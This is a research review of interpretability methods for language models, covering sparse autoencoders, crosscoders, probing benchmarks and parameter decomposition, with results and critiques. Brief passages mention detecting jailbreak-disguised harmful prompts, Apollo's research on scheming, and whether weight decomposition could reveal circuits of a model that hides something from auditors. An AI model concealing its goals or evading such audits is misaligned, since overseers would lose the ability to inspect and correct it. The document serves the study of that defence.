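In its early papers, Anthropic hoped that researchers could list all the features in a model, which would allow statements such as "this model will never lie". A complete list makes sense only if there is one correct set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI tested this by training the same SAE twice on the same model, with the same settings and the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, differed.

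The features of two SAEs come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the pairing twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

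| SAEs | Features shared or unique |
|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32,768 features, two seeds | 42% shared |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,072 features | 30% shared |
| Pythia 160M, nine seeds | About 35% of an SAE's features found in no other |

Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One Pythia SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An AI model rated how well the label fit the feature at 0.865 out of 1, and the other SAE had no similar feature. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some meaningful features.

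Earlier work by other researchers was more encouraging, finding that over 90% of features were shared between seeds on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to that work's older SAE design and smaller dictionaries. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlap more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Longer training raises the overlap, and larger dictionaries lower it. Dictionaries have grown with the size of the models, so the problem gets worse on the larger models, where researchers most want a full list of features. Google DeepMind's team also told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, which may partly explain another group's finding that features matched well between neighbouring Gemma layers.

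Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, and that other ways would also work. This is compatible with most uses of SAEs. For example, a feature can steer the model even if a second SAE would not have found it. But it does mean that researchers can't conclude a feature is absent from the model just because one SAE's dictionary lacks it.

Later work has looked for more stable dictionaries. In February 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues, including Martin Wattenberg, proposed one for image models. Researchers were still studying the problem in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* appeared.

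### Good scores on random models

AI models write labels for SAE features and also score how well the labels fit. A high average score suggests that the SAE has found concepts the language model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), all at the University of Bristol, tested that inference on untrained models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

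They used EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, with or without its original token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start
- the model as it was before any training
- a control that received fresh random noise for every token, so that even the same word never looked the same twice

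A large Llama model wrote labels for 100 sampled features per SAE, then judged passages with marked tokens. The marked tokens had activated the feature in only some of the passages. The score is the AUC, the chance that the judge rates a random correctly marked passage above a random incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The random models scored close to the trained one, and only the noise control fell to about chance. The scores were closest in the larger models. In the smallest, the trained model had a clearer lead, which fits what Anthropic found in 2023 when it ran a similar control on a one-layer model. Anthropic's control was sound, but its reassuring result didn't carry over to larger models.

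A random network can score well because it treats each token consistently. Every "Texas" enters with the same numbers, and random layers turn them into another pattern that still marks "Texas". An SAE can find that pattern, and a judge can easily recognise "activates on the word Texas", even if the model has learned nothing about Texas.

The features did differ in how many different tokens each one responds to, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature that activates only on "Texas" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on "Texas", "Austin", "Dallas" and "Houston" has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, as it should if features become more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

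The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like an attack on SAEs. The current title attributes the problem to the scoring, which is a better reading of the evidence. Heap and colleagues write that they don't claim SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained model, and they recommend a random model as a routine comparison. Researchers were still asking a similar question a year later in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders: Do SAEs Beat Random Baselines?* (2026).

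### Features that look new after fine-tuning

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it. Unwanted behaviour such as flattery can enter at that stage, so it would help to have a list of what changed. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. It is an SAE that reads the activations of both models and describes them with one set of feature strengths, but it has separate decoder directions for each model:

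- base activation ≈ *f*₁ × *d*₁(base) + *f*₂ × *d*₂(base) + …
- chat activation ≈ *f*₁ × *d*₁(chat) + *f*₂ × *d*₂(chat) + …
- penalty = λ × the sum of *f*ⱼ × (length of *d*ⱼ(base) + length of *d*ⱼ(chat))

If a feature's base direction has shrunk to zero length, the base model doesn't seem to use that feature. Anthropic's researchers treated such "chat-only" features as candidates for concepts that fine-tuning had added.

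In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder sorted features neatly into base-only, shared and chat-only groups, as Anthropic's had. They then showed two ways the penalty can put a feature in the wrong group.

One is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept is strong in the chat model but contributes only 0.05 to the base model's activation. With λ at 0.2, including that contribution would reduce the squared error by 0.0025 but add 0.01 to the penalty. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, even though the base model represents the concept.

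The other is *latent decoupling*, where a shared concept can appear as a chat-only feature plus a base-only feature that always activate together, instead of as one feature with two directions. The penalty adds up the same lengths in both cases, so training doesn't favor the single feature, which is the more accurate description.

To find the misplaced features, the team took each chat-only feature and found the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations and the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The first divided by the second is roughly 0 if the concept is really absent from the base model and 1 if it is equally present in both. To tell the two faults apart, they also calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

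Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features and has no penalty on the length of their directions. Training therefore no longer pushes small base directions to zero, and splitting one concept into two features uses two of the limited active slots. Most of its chat-only features passed. The team also added chat-only features to the base model's activations, let the chat model's later layers finish the computation, and measured how close the result came to the real chat model's output. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half of the features that BatchTopK ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify which features closed more of the gap.

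The surviving features include one for questions about the model's own feelings, one for false statements by the user, and several for different reasons to refuse a request. About 40% of them activate mainly on the special tokens that mark who is speaking.

This critique improved the method it criticised, but the team lists some limits. Most of the work used the middle layer of one small model, with smaller checks on Llama and other models. The crosscoder's reconstruction errors still contain much of the difference between the base and chat models. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that fine-tuning has put to a new use. The project mixes outside and lab work, since it came out of MATS with Nanda as supervisor.

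### Steering against simple baselines

Golden Gate Claude made SAEs look like a promising way to control a model, but few people had compared them with the obvious alternative of asking the model to talk about the bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford and the Pr(AI)²R Group, including Potts and Geiger, did so in *AxBench* (2025). *AxBench* compared SAEs with prompting on 500 concepts at each of four places in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Google's SAEs, so each had a feature that was supposed to match it.

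In the steering test, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its reply. An AI judge scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. This matters because strong steering often produces text that is full of the concept but ignores the question. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish passages that contain a concept from those that don't, and the score is again the AUC.

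| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, Stanford's new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Anthropic's persona vectors use the difference of averages. This method beat the SAEs on both tests, with 144 examples per concept and almost no compute. A written prompt was far better at steering than either method.

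The detection scores need careful reading because counting words alone scores 0.914. The test passages must therefore be easy to tell apart by vocabulary, probably because an AI model wrote them. An SAE feature also does well at detection when a researcher picks it using labelled examples, which suggests that many of Neuronpedia's labels are poor. Wu and colleagues write that automatic labels lean towards single words and partly explain the SAEs' poor results. Picking features with labelled examples didn't improve steering, though.

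Wu and colleagues proposed their own method for working with activations rather than concluding that people should abandon the approach. ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, for both detection and steering. It performed nearly as well as a written prompt on the smaller model, but not on the larger one.

The main reply in defence of SAEs also came from outside the labs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), from the Technical University of Denmark, call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. When they chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. If that result holds, the right directions were already in the dictionary and the original test had mostly picked the wrong ones. But the appeal of SAEs was that they find concepts without labelled examples, and this result required supervision. In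 the original results, LoRA also did much worse than a written prompt.

### Probing, and Google DeepMind's negative results

SAEs might also help with building probes for known concepts. A classifier trained on thousands of raw activation entries can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample, and using sixteen meaningful features instead should reduce that risk. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that classifiers built on SAE features did slightly better than ordinary ones on one dataset.

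In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained on SAE features across 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines, false logic or basketball players. They used Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from Fudan. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use the raw activations.

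Picking the best test result after the fact would favour whichever side had more methods to choose from. So they imitated a working researcher, who chooses a method on validation data and only then sees the test result. They compared a researcher who has SAE probes among the options with one who doesn't. The extra option can lower the test score. For example, if an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test, the researcher who has both picks the SAE probe and ends up with 0.88 instead of 0.90.

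With plenty of data, the researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result fell slightly. The team then tested harder conditions, where SAEs should have the advantage. With few examples or very unequal classes, adding SAEs gave no meaningful gain on average. When the team corrupted some training labels, SAE probes didn't beat ordinary ones either.

SAE probes also did worse on eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. In one case, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

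#### Retesting Anthropic's result

Anthropic's classifiers used every token in a passage, whereas these probes used only the last. Anthropic kept each feature's highest strength anywhere in the passage, a step called max-pooling, and did the same for each raw activation entry in the baseline. That handicaps the baseline, because a raw entry usually doesn't represent a particular concept, so its maximum means little.

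Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. This is the share of datasets on which SAE probes won:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or learned attention | 8.7% |

The SAE's advantage shrank by more than half once the baseline was also given the whole passage. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't get Anthropic's dataset, so they can't rule out that it is among the minority of datasets where SAEs truly are better.

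The researchers had been more hopeful in an earlier post. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative". They also compared eight SAE designs, from the original 2023 ReLU version to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better with 16 features, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Better reconstruction at the same sparsity, which most designers had aimed for, improved performance on the task only a little.

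#### The March 2025 results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been running its own test, which it published in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Ordinary probes did better on new kinds of jailbreak than probes using a few SAE features, though the team had expected the reverse, for the reason Kantamneni and colleagues gave. The team called linear probes "really good and cheap" and said it was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being, citing parallel work as well as its own.

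This was unusually frank for a lab that had used so much compute on Gemma Scope half a year before. It doesn't independently confirm the academic result, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. MIT researchers led the probing paper and did the work in MATS, so it combines outside and lab research.

### Discovery instead of detection

These tests favour the baselines because the researcher already knows the concept and usually has labelled examples of it, which can be used to train a probe. SAEs should be most useful to a researcher who doesn't know what to look for. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and three co-authors made this argument in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The same five had already written a paper about using SAEs to generate hypotheses, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026)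 cites both.

The probing study contains two examples of such discoveries. One of its datasets, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or not. A single SAE feature conflicted with many of the labels, and the sentences it picked out were often ungrammatical. When the researchers had three AI models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the official labels. In another dataset, of human and AI writing, the best feature responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style.

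Kantamneni and colleagues count neither case as a success for SAEs, because an ordinary probe led to the same conclusions when they went back and tried it. That seems a little harsh, since the SAEs did reveal the problems first. But the researchers could have started with the probe, as someone with a dataset normally would. They grant that SAE features already have labels on Neuronpedia, and that an SAE can separate several patterns where a probe blends them into one score.

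SAE faults also do less damage when researchers use SAEs for discovery. If absorption or an unlucky seed hides a concept, the researcher loses one lead and can train another SAE, whereas an auditor who relies on the same SAE to certify that the concept is absent may certify something false. There is still less evidence for the discovery argument than against SAEs as detectors, because it is hard to count what researchers would otherwise have missed.

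### Who found the faults first

Lab researchers had noticed several of these problems before outsiders published on them:

| Problem | Lab work | Outside or mixed critique |
|---|---|---|
| Features miss cases they should catch | Anthropic reports low recall, July 2024 | Chanin and colleagues, September 2024 |
| Random models score well | Anthropic runs a control and finds a clear gap, 2023 | Heap and colleagues, January 2025 |
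| Steering is weak or harms the replies | Anthropic reports a trade-off, 2024 | Wu and colleagues, January 2025 |
| Probes do as well without SAEs | Google DeepMind, March 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 |
| Sparsity penalties shrink features | Anthropic and Google DeepMind on SAEs, 2024 | Minder and colleagues on crosscoders, April 2025 |

The table omits random seeds because the earlier results that Paulo and Belrose discuss mostly supported the opposite conclusion. The outside group seems to have reported this problem first.

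On absorption and steering, the labs noticed a problem and outsiders supplied an explanation or a systematic comparison. Anthropic knew that features missed cases, and Chanin and colleagues explained why and gave designers a measure of the problem that they could try to reduce. The two groups worked on probing in parallel, and Google DeepMind would almost certainly have published its negative result without the MIT students. Outsiders also had few negative results to build on. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind co-wrote one, on removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model. Geiger co-wrote the other, in which SAE features were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography.

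The critics relied heavily on the labs' openness. Three of the six studies used Gemma Scope, which Google had paid for and released. Anthropic's equivalent claims about Claude are harder to test, as the missing dataset in the probing study shows.

### The case against the whole programme

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go much further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to compress its enormous number of parameters into an explanation a person can follow. They point to years of investment with little practical return, including Google DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs. They would rather study a model's representations from the top down, by looking for the directions that correspond to concepts people care about. The AxBench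 results for this alternative are mixed. The difference of averages, a top-down method, beat the SAEs. But linear artificial tomography, another top-down method, from a 2023 paper Hendrycks co-wrote, scored 0.127 at steering, below the SAEs' 0.165, and a written prompt beat all of these methods.

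## Parameter decomposition and other research led from outside the labs

The software, replications and critiques described so far mostly deal with methods that a lab team was also using. Outsiders have also pursued questions of their own. A question or method counts here as a *separate line of research* if outsiders lead it and no lab team staffs it at a similar scale. A method that outsiders invented may not qualify, because a lab may have more people working on the same question.

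Parameter decomposition comes closest to meeting it. The method splits a model's weights into parts that each do one job, whereas SAEs split activations. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq worked on all three versions, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire.

### Why split the weights?

A model's weights carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. Goodfire compares weights to a program's code and activations to its thoughts. A transcoder imitates a layer's computation with a new, much wider network, so it can give the right outputs by a method the original layer doesn't use. For example, transcoders showed a lookup table for addition where the model may have used a circular representation of numbers.

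Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give two practical reasons to care about this mismatch. Researchers who understand only the imitation don't know which weights to edit to change the model's behaviour precisely. They also can't easily predict whether their explanation will hold on a different kind of text. Methods that work on MLPs have also been hard to apply to attention, while parameter decomposition treats every weight matrix the same way.

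The method rebuilds the model from pieces of its own weights, so any combination of the pieces is still a network with the original architecture. Sharkey described this as a sort of "model unmerging", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*.

The pieces, or *components*, are usually matrices of the simplest kind, which mathematicians call rank-one. Such a component has a read direction *v* and a write direction *u*. Given an activation *x*, it measures how much of *x* lies along *v* and writes that amount of *u*:

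- output of one component = (*v* · *x*) × *u*
- weight matrix *W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + a small leftover

A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

### A toy model

Take again the layer that represents France, baseball and legal language with two numbers per token. Suppose a weight matrix connects it to three neurons, one for each concept, and each neuron then applies ReLU. The matrix splits into three components:

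| Component | Reads | Writes to | Amount for a France token, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | Neuron 1 | 2 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | Neuron 2 | −1 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | Neuron 3 | −1 |

The three components add up exactly to the original matrix. On the France token the neurons output 2, 0 and 0, because ReLU turns both negative numbers into zero. Removing B, C, both, or half of either changes nothing, but removing A changes the answer. The layer therefore needs only A for this token, and it would need only B for a baseball token.

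*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for the components. They must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

A bad decomposition can still meet these conditions. Suppose the text contains two France tokens, "Paris" at (2, 0) and "Lyon" at (1, 0). The decomposition could contain two copies of A, one marked as needed only for "Paris" and the other only for "Lyon", plus a leftover component equal to minus A that keeps the total correct. If researchers test it by removing everything marked as unneeded, it gives the right output for both tokens. But it implies that the layer treats "Paris" and "Lyon" differently when it doesn't.

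The cheat fails when researchers leave some of the unneeded components in place. These are the outputs of neuron 1 on "Paris":

| "Lyon" copy | Leftover | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 2 (correct) |
| Half kept | Removed | 3 |
| Kept | Removed | 4 |
| Removed | Kept | 0 |

The correct decomposition gives 2 however much of B and C is removed. Later versions of the method therefore require the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded components is partly or fully removed. The rule also covers two components that cancel each other, such as +3 and −3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as needed.

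### From attributions to an adversary

Apollo researchers published Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun, Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Sharkey, describes a procedure that estimates with gradients how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then keeps only the *k* components with the largest estimates. Training reduces three quantities:

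- the difference between the original weights and the sum of all components
- the difference between the original output and the output from the *k* kept components
- the total rank of the kept components, where rank counts the independent directions that a matrix reads and writes

In APD, each component is a full set of weights for the entire model. The language model the team decomposed in 2026 has 28 million weights outside its token tables and about 10,000 components, so APD would have needed about 280 billion numbers. Gradient estimates can also be wrong. For the MLP neuron in the example, the estimated effect was 2 and the true effect was 1.

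Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, solved much of the storage problem by using rank-one components within single matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a component takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with a second neural network, which looks at the model's activations and gives each component an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each token. Training then tests these predictions:

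1. For each component, the program draws a random amount *m* between *g* and 1.
2. It multiplies each component by its amount and runs the model on the resulting weights.
3. It compares the output with the original output.

A component with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 may keep any share of its strength. Training penalises high importances, so the second network lowers them wherever it can do so while preserving the output. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the process to Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without letting it fall. The developers reported that SPD recovered the known mechanisms of toy models better than APD did and avoided shrinking the learned weights.

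Random tests can miss rare but damaging combinations of removals. In the Paris example, drawing both unneeded amounts at random gives an average squared error of about 0.67, but the worst choice gives 4. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved to language models, they found that decompositions trained only on random removals could break badly when someone deliberately chose harmful removals.

Their new version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an *adversary*, an optimiser that adjusts the amounts step by step to make the output as wrong as it can. It may change only what the importances permit. The complete loss has five terms:

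- loss = 0.5 × adversarial error + 0.5 × random error + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10⁷ × leftover

The two error terms are KL divergences between the changed and original outputs. The importance term adds up the importances, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The leftover term is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.

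The frequency term discourages components that do two unrelated jobs. For a component needed on *s* tokens, it is roughly *s* × log₂(1 + *s*). One component needed on 6 tokens gives 6 × log₂ 7 = 16.8, while two components needed on 3 tokens each give 3 × log₂ 4 = 6 apiece, or 12 in total. The importance term is the same in both cases, so training favors splitting the component.

An adversary with no limits would make even good decompositions fail. Suppose 100 unneeded components each add or subtract 0.1, and together they cancel out. Removing a random amount of each typically shifts the output by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't regard such a combination as a real fault, because it wouldn't come up by chance. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary remove the same amounts for every text in a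 batch, which limits it to faults that recur across texts.

### What the 2026 paper decomposed

Goodfire published its summary of the work on 5 May 2026. Bushnaq and colleagues had trained their own four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model on the Pile, a public text collection. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices, but not the tables that convert tokens into activations and back. They allowed 38,912 components, and training used about 10,000 of them. The model needed an average of 205 per token, about 2% of those in use.

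They then measured how well the model predicted text with different components in place. *Compute recovered* is the share of the original training run after which the original model had reached the same loss:

| Components kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
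| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

OpenAI's SAE for one layer of GPT-4 recovered about 10% by the same measure. The team calls the comparison favourable because its decomposition covers the whole model. But that model is much smaller than GPT-4, so the comparison is weak evidence of how VPD would perform at GPT-4's size.

The results against the adversary are worse. With 20 steps of optimisation, the KL divergence was 0.83. At that divergence, if the original model were certain of the next word, the altered model would give that word a probability of about 44%. The divergence was 25 with 160 steps and 40 with 320, so the output no longer resembled the original model's. Some combinations of components that the method marks as unneeded can therefore still ruin the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible, but they don't know how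 much is enough.

#### Comparison with transcoders

At the same sparsity, VPD lost less accuracy than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all three measures of sparsity the team used. The comparison was uneven because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When the team matched the training goals, VPD was no longer clearly better, although it generalized better than the transcoders when tested on a goal other than the one it was trained on.

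The team also asked an AI judge to find the one passage in a set that didn't activate a component. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The judge did about as well with VPD's components as with ordinary transcoder features, once the team ignored tokens where a component's importance was below 0.1.

The most distinctive result is that VPD seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger SAE or transcoder dictionary can keep dividing a feature into narrower ones, such as cats into Siamese and Persian. The team trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of components, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 of them activated at least once in a million tokens. For transcoders, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This suggests that VPD stops finding new components once it has found the pieces that the weights contain,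 though so far the evidence comes from this model and a few smaller ones.

#### Attention and brackets

In attention, a model compares a *query* from the current token with *keys* from earlier ones to set how much it draws on each. Each layer does this in several parallel heads, and researchers have usually studied one head at a time. In layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0), VPD found one query component and one key component that together make the model attend to recent tokens. The model needed the query component on 96.7% of tokens and the key component on 99.8%. Both had weight in all six heads. When the team removed query components one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Studying only the head that attends most to the previous token would have missed part of the mechanism.

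Another test used a prompt that opened an angle bracket and continued "u , v". The model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two important components lowered this to 0.158, removing the other to 0.243, and removing both to 0.046. Much of the probability then went to other closing symbols, so the model still predicted a closing symbol but could no longer pick the right kind.

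The team also drew two attribution graphs of this prediction. The first kept the smallest set of components that gives the right answer when all the others are removed, and had 14. The second kept enough components to withstand the adversary, and had 158. The smaller graph failed completely once the adversary could bring other components back in. In a forum post announcing the paper, the team argues that this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, because they either remove parts at random or look for the largest set they can remove. The warning is fair, but the evidence comes from a tiny model on a simple prompt, and other methods may not fail in the same way.

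#### Editing the weights by hand

If components are real mechanisms, editing one should change a single behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that activates on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects.

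They compared it with LoRA, which learns a similar small change from examples:

| Method | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger |
| LoRA with 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

The hand edit needed no labelled examples, which may matter when examples are hard to get. But the team says it picked the task because the model seemed to have a few components used only for that task, so the experiment shows only that such an edit can work.

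### Costs and objections

The second network, which predicts the importances, takes a lot of compute. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training used about 13 billion tokens, over 400,000 steps of 32,768 tokens each. Google used a similar amount of text for one Gemma Scope SAE, but one VPD run covers all 24 matrices. Each step also requires several passes through the model for the adversary's search.

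Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet applied VPD to a model that people use, though they write in their forum post that the approach is now "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. But *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) reports that VPD's components scored close to chance on interpretability in larger models. It proposes tying the components to features in the activations, so that each component reads some features and writes others. That may scale better, but it could bring back some of the difficulties with activation features that parameter decomposition was meant to avoid.

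Decomposing only what the model uses on a chosen kind of text takes less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests this approach, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), a project supported by MATS, pursues it on a model with 12 blocks, three times as many as the model in Goodfire's study. Such a decomposition would be incomplete, and an auditor would have to know in advance which text to choose.

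A reader of the *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* post objected to the sum condition, arguing that if a matrix only passes features along, the method must return either an exact basis or the entire matrix. Suppose the matrix in the toy layer copies the two numbers unchanged. Three components, each reading and writing one concept's direction at two-thirds strength, add up to that matrix. But on the France token, the France component supplies only 1.33 of the required 2, and the other two supply the remaining 0.67. The copy needs all three components on every token, so splitting the matrix by concept achieves nothing.

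The objection is weaker when a nonlinear step follows, as ReLU did in the first toy model, because that step can remove small contributions. VPD can benefit from this because it judges removals by the model's final output, after all the nonlinear steps. The sum condition is still an assumption, since a network could contain mechanisms that researchers can switch off separately but whose weights don't simply add together.

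Another reader asked whether the method finds only what the model rarely uses, since the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those of a model trying not to get caught, might be active on most tokens. One author replied that VPD found the recent-token components even though they are active almost everywhere, but conceded that it would have trouble with many circuits that are all active on every token in the same layer. In theory, training should separate two circuits as long as the model sometimes uses one without the other, but nobody has shown this under realistic conditions. This may be the most serious objection for an auditor, since a model that always hides something would be the hardest case.

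Bushnaq and colleagues add that their attribution graphs aren't full explanations either, since nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.

### From Apollo to Goodfire

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) still described the organisation's technical work as evaluations and interpretability. By then, its interpretability team had published three papers, including one on end-to-end SAE training, and Apollo planned to continue fundamental work. The APD paper came out a month later.

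By June 2025 Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, had left for Goodfire (Filan, 2025, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*). Braun and Bushnaq also moved there. SPD came out that month under Goodfire's name, but according to a footnote, most of the work was done at Apollo. Heimersheim, another APD author, went to the non-profit FAR.AI and, after February 2026, to Google DeepMind.

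Apollo doesn't appear to have given a public reason for ending its interpretability work. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited fast-growing demand for its safety research and evaluations, and planned to spend more on research, evaluations and governance and to build products for monitoring AI agents. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) described a research agenda on whether and how *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers don't share, will arise in future systems. Apollo may have dropped interpretability for work that clients wanted, or because the people who did it left, and the dates fit both explanations.

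Parameter decomposition depends on so few people that Apollo's exit could have ended it if Goodfire hadn't hired the researchers. The group has grown a little since then. The 2026 paper had eight authors, including three at MATS and one independent researcher, and MATS now offers places with Sharkey and Bushnaq as mentors.

#### Does it meet the condition?

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind is known to have a parameter decomposition team. Anthropic's researchers follow the work closely, since the acknowledgements in the 2026 paper list Chris Olah for extended correspondence and Joshua Batson, Emmanuel Ameisen and others for technical discussion. Google DeepMind is an unlikely place for such work because it has turned away from complete reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

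The closest lab project is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that 12 to 31% of the weights in such a model have a single short description of what they do. OpenAI's approach trains new models to have readable weights, while parameter decomposition explains the weights of an existing model. Parameter decomposition is therefore a distinct outside contribution, though outsiders aren't the only ones working on how to read weights.

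### Other research that outsiders lead

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan, developed Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention. Lorsa uses many more heads than the original layer, and each head writes in a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 heads per layer, the team found a family of Lorsa heads that each perform one arithmetic operation. Attention has also been studied at Anthropic, where Harish Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to it in 2025. Goodfire's VPD is now a competing approach, and nobody has published a direct comparison of Lorsa and VPD on the same model.

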